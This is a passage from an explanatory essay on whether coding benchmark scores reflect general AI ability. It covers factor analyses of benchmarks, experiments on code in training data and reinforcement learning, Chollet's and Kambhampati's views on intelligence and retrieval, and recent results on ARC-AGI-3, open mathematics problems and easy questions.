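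Coding tests are a substantial part of this general factor. In Epoch AI's analysis, a test of editing code in several languages had almost the largest weight of any benchmark (0.29), just behind GPQA Diamond (0.30), a set of graduate-level science questions. SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23, close to that of a hard mathematics test.

Epoch AI also found a weak second factor, which it calls "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. These models did better than their general level would predict at computer use and other agentic tasks, and worse at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The factor is barely larger than chance would produce, but it fits the common view of Anthropic's priorities. It also suggests that work on agentic coding did not make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

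Krakauer removed the general factor and examined the scores that remained. These leftover HumanEval scores correlated positively with those on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems (+0.53), and negatively with those on GPQA (−0.68). Part of the negative result is an artefact. Each model's leftover scores add up to roughly zero, so with five benchmarks they correlate at about −0.25 on average even if the benchmarks have no further relationship. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The positive correlation between HumanEval and GSM8K is more informative, and it makes sense because both consist of short exercises that a model can solve in a few routine steps.

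Newer coding tests don't form a group of their own either. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on 12 benchmarks in July 2026. The usual rule for counting factors supported only one, but in an exploratory analysis with three, Terminal-Bench grouped with a test of paid professional tasks, and SciCode, a test of programming for scientific research, grouped with GPQA. Misra and colleagues' finding that rankings on tests of library versions barely agree with rankings on contest problems also suggests that "coding" covers several skills. Some of these seem closer to skills outside programming than to each other.

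A single general score still predicts much of models' performance on work-related benchmarks. Zhu held out each of four such benchmarks in turn, including Terminal-Bench, and predicted models' scores on it from their average on the other 11. The average explained 77% of the variation, and using three factors instead explained 81%. The 11 included an older and harder selection of Terminal-Bench tasks, which made the prediction somewhat easier.

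### What the correlations can't tell a buyer

Scores on two benchmarks can be correlated simply because newer models do better on both. Krakauer's sample includes older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 as well as the first models trained to reason at length, and the later models are better at nearly everything. Release date alone accounts for 47% of the variation in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA scores. Two tests with those figures would have a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, even if release date were the only thing affecting both.

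Removing the trend over time weakens the general factor but doesn't eliminate it. Its share fell from 90% to 77% in Krakauer's data. In Zhu's, it fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variation that benchmarks share, though the sample is too small to be sure there was a real fall. So among models of the same age, those that are good at code still tend to be good at other things. Model size may be part of the reason. Zhu cites an earlier study of 591 models in which the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters.

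Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so any real improvement helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for the work on each ability. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as better evidence.

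A correlation between coding scores and other scores may not hold for a model trained for one kind of test. Suppose scores on coding and legal questions have a correlation of 0.8 among general-purpose models. A developer then trains one of these models only on contest problems until its coding score is two standard deviations higher. The correlation predicts that its legal score will rise by 1.6 standard deviations, but the model has learned nothing about law. The prediction fails because the correlation came from models whose developers had worked on both subjects. NVIDIA's small contest model was trained in this specialized way, so its medals aren't enough to predict its scores outside contests.

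Factor analysis also misses weaknesses that all models share, because it uses only the differences between their scores. If every model scores zero on a task, that task can't affect the result. The analysis could therefore find one dominant factor even if every model were excellent at Python and very bad at a language like Gleam.

### More code in the training data

To find out whether code improves other abilities, researchers can train models that differ only in how much code they learn from. In one part of the best-known experiment of this kind, *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained six small models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the total. The model with 25% code did best at reasoning in ordinary language, scoring 3.4% higher than the model with none. But it scored 3.4% lower on factual knowledge, and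 the model with 75% code scored 31% lower. The model trained only on code was 18.3% worse at reasoning than the one trained only on text.

The order of training also mattered. A model trained first on equal parts code and text, then mainly on text, was 8.2% better at reasoning than a text-only model. Many developers already included code in the training data of models that weren't meant for programming, and results like this supported the practice. However, these gains were relative, and the models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

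Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) either replaced ordinary text with code or added code to a fixed amount of text. Training on code made results vary more from task to task and raised performance on the best quarter of tasks. In the small models studied in *The Magic Correlations* (2026), raising the share of code from 25% to 45% was associated with worse scores on questions about everyday physical situations and somewhat better scores on questions about social situations. The lower scores on physical questions are plausible because programs rarely describe physical events.

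A much larger experiment found that training on pure code, meaning runnable programs without explanations or comments, made models worse at mathematics. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and trained models with and without the pure code, keeping pages that mix code with prose in both cases. The models trained with pure code were much better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on average on mathematics. The loss was concentrated in hard problems. These models scored 47% lower on a set of olympiad problems but almost the same on GSM8K.

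Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came partly from mixed material. Aryabumi and colleagues, for instance, had counted web pages and formatted documents as a kind of code. This is a good explanation, but the 14.38% has to be interpreted in light of the fixed total amount of training. When the researchers removed the code, they replaced it with more of everything else, including mathematics. The experiment therefore shows that training on a trillion tokens of code improves mathematical ability less than training on a trillion tokens of the alternatives, though code may still help.

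In the same study, training on mathematics raised scores by 37% on Codeforces problems and 11% on LiveCodeBench, but lowered them by 6% on MBPP's short exercises and 17% on a test of predicting what a program does. Contest problems apparently have more in common with mathematics than with some other programming tasks.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to recognise the look of code, then used it to pick out mathematical texts with a similar structure, such as indented, step-by-step derivations. Replacing ordinary mathematical text with these raised mathematics scores by 17.56% on average and lowered coding scores by only about 1%. This supports the idea that explicit, step-by-step working, which pure code often lacks, is what carries over from one subject to another.

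### Rewards for correct programs

Most of the recent progress in coding has come from reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested how far the benefits of training on one subject extend to others. They trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects, one subject per copy.

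The model improved at mathematics, code and science even when it had practised a different subject. It improved substantially at logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" only when it practised those tasks themselves. The simulation result is the most surprising. In that task, the model reads a short program and works out its output or input without running it. Practice at writing code did not help the model much with this, although a person who had spent weeks writing programs would surely get better at it.

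Cheng and colleagues propose that models see a lot of mathematics, code and science in their initial training, so practice in any subject can bring out abilities they already have. For less familiar tasks, the model has to learn something new. If that is right, much of the apparent transfer from coding is the model getting better at using what it already knew.

The training method can matter more than the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and the other to imitate correct solutions that a larger model had written.

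| Benchmark | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions exactly) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Both copies became far better at mathematics, and their scores in the first row are nearly equal. But the copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved at programming, while the one trained by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. This clearly shows that a high score in one subject is a poor guide to ability in others unless one knows how the model achieved it. The gains from reinforcement learning may be somewhat inflated, though, because the starting model had not been trained to answer questions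 properly, and some of its improvement could come from learning to give answers in a usable form.

Two studies found that training on code helped with mathematics less than training on mathematics helped with code. *ROSS* (2026) further trained a 35-billion-parameter model on selected parts of its own earlier attempts. Training on mathematics improved every coding and instruction-following score the study measured, while training on code barely changed the average mathematics score, which went from 74.2 to 75.0. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to choose the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematics helped them choose between programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. The paper attributes this to unit tests that sometimes pass bad programs and fail good ones, which makes the reward for code less reliable than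 the reward for mathematics.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports partly conflicting results. In its experiments, training on mathematics often lowered coding scores. Training on code improved performance on most other tasks in models already trained to follow instructions. It could hurt a model without that training, because learning the rigid format of code stopped the model from giving answers in the expected form. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that code training can help with nearby subjects such as mathematics and science under the right conditions, but there is little sign that it helps with everything.

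### Retrieval, skill and intelligence

Whether coding problems require a general ability depends partly on how models solve them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that they do it by approximate retrieval. On this view, a model puts together a likely answer from material that resembles the question, rather than looking up a stored answer word for word. He argued that people mistake this for reasoning because they can't tell how much similar material the model has seen. He still considers models useful for suggesting answers, as long as something else checks them.

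The main evidence came from puzzles about stacking blocks in a required order. GPT-4 solved some of them, but its success rate fell sharply when Kambhampati's group replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words. The logic of the puzzles was unchanged, so a system reasoning about that logic should have done about as well. The group later tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. It solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles and about half of the renamed ones, a large improvement over GPT-4, but the gap between the two versions was still large.

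NVIDIA's contest system works much as Kambhampati recommends, with a model that proposes many programs and a judge that finds the good ones. Programming suits this approach unusually well because tests can reject bad guesses. Success in such a contest therefore doesn't refute the view that language models do approximate retrieval. But that view becomes hard to test if "approximate" covers any new combination of known techniques. Much of what human contestants and mathematicians do would then count as retrieval too.

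François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, makes a different argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). As Krakauer summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can buy skill with enough training data without the model gaining any general ability to reason. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, for a task that a system has learned to do well,

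efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

One measure of intelligence is a fraction whose numerator is how far a task goes beyond what the system has practised. By this measure, a system that reaches the same skill with less help from its designers and less practice is more intelligent.

By this standard, two contestants with the same score can differ enormously. NVIDIA's smaller model learned from 1.2 million written solutions. A student who read one a minute for eight hours a day would need almost seven years to read them all. The model's gold-medal score is evidence of skill, but it is poor evidence of efficiency because the model needed so much practice. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the model started without a childhood's experience or whatever evolution built into the human brain. Chollet's definition takes both into account in principle,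 but nobody knows how to measure them.

The practical reply is that customers don't care how a model acquired its skills. If developers train models on enough kinds of task, few requests will fall outside what the models have practised, and customers will seldom notice that the models learn slowly. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this strategy, but points out that in practice developers must pay for each improvement separately. The reply is convincing for common work, such as building a website with popular tools. It is much weaker for private programming languages and brand-new libraries, because someone has to produce the practice material first.

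### Python with lists numbered from one

Changing the rules of a familiar task is a direct way to test these views. Python numbers the positions in a list from zero, so item 1 in a list of 10, 20 and 30 is 20. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented a version of Python that numbers positions from one, so item 1 is 10. They told models about the change and asked them to predict what programs would do and to write new ones. They made similar changes to other tasks, such as asking for sums in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100.

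GPT-4 and the other models did substantially worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. The researchers used simpler questions to check whether the models had understood the new rules, and found that misunderstanding explained only part of the drop. The result fits neither pure recitation, which would have led to almost complete failure, nor a fully general ability to program, which would have left performance almost unchanged.

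A fair comparison with people would have to account for checking. An experienced Python programmer would also make mistakes after such a change, out of habit, but probably few if given time to check. The models of 2023 usually answered without much checking. Current models reason for longer and can run code, so the 2023 scores don't show how well they would do.

Tests in unfamiliar programming languages provide newer evidence. In *EsoLang-Bench*, the models that solved every problem in Python solved at most 11% in languages invented as jokes. Giagnorio and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring what Chollet means by intelligence, because it records how much practice a model needed. Their model, already good at Python, solved 12% of the harder problems after further training on 28 million tokens of material on the Gleam language, roughly as much text as 200 novels. A good Python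 programmer can learn to write simple programs in a new language from one short book.

That strongly supports Chollet's distinction for this model. It is weaker evidence about the best agents of late 2026, because Giagnorio and colleagues didn't let their model read the manual, run its program and try again. The joke-language test did allow this, and scores stayed low, but those languages are hard for anybody.

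All these results suggest that models can pass ordinary coding tests without a general problem-solving ability. The same models passed the ordinary version of a task but failed a changed version that would have given a person with that ability much less trouble.

### Games, theorems and easy questions

Evidence from outside coding is more favourable to models. Chollet's ARC tests are meant to measure how well a system works out new rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places the system in small game-like environments without telling it how they work. People could solve all the environments, but the best models scored under 1% at launch. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup. Astra had also scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, in a run that the ARC Prize Foundation verified.

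The models had to discover each game's rules while playing, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that they only retrieve answers. It is less clear how efficiently they learn. Developers knew the format for eight months and may have trained models on many similar games, in which case part of the rise came from that practice rather than from more efficient learning. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores also shows how much performance depends on the software around the model.

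Mathematics is stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody can have trained a model on the solution to an open problem. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, which suggests that models do more than search for them. The share was slightly larger among human results of the past decade.

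Proofs like these can still combine known techniques, as most human proofs do, and people guided some of the work. But they show that AI systems can solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, which most people would call general problem-solving. They are consistent with the claim that models good at code are good at other things, but they don't show that practice at code caused the mathematical ability, or that a coding test would have revealed it. A developer can reach a high contest score with a broadly capable model or by drilling a much smaller one on contest problems, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which method was used.

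Like contest problems, mathematical theorems suit models because they are stated precisely and a computer can often check the proofs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. The questions came from ones that some model had already got wrong, so models probably make fewer errors on everyday questions.

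We would expect a person who could settle a famous conjecture to get such questions right consistently, and we would expect the same of a model if problem-solving were a single general ability. Errors in seeing what was in a picture caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with questions in text. A model can therefore be extremely good at problems it can work through in words and still misread a simple image. In software work, it might write a correct program for a web page but not notice that one button covers another, a mistake that contest problems don't test for.
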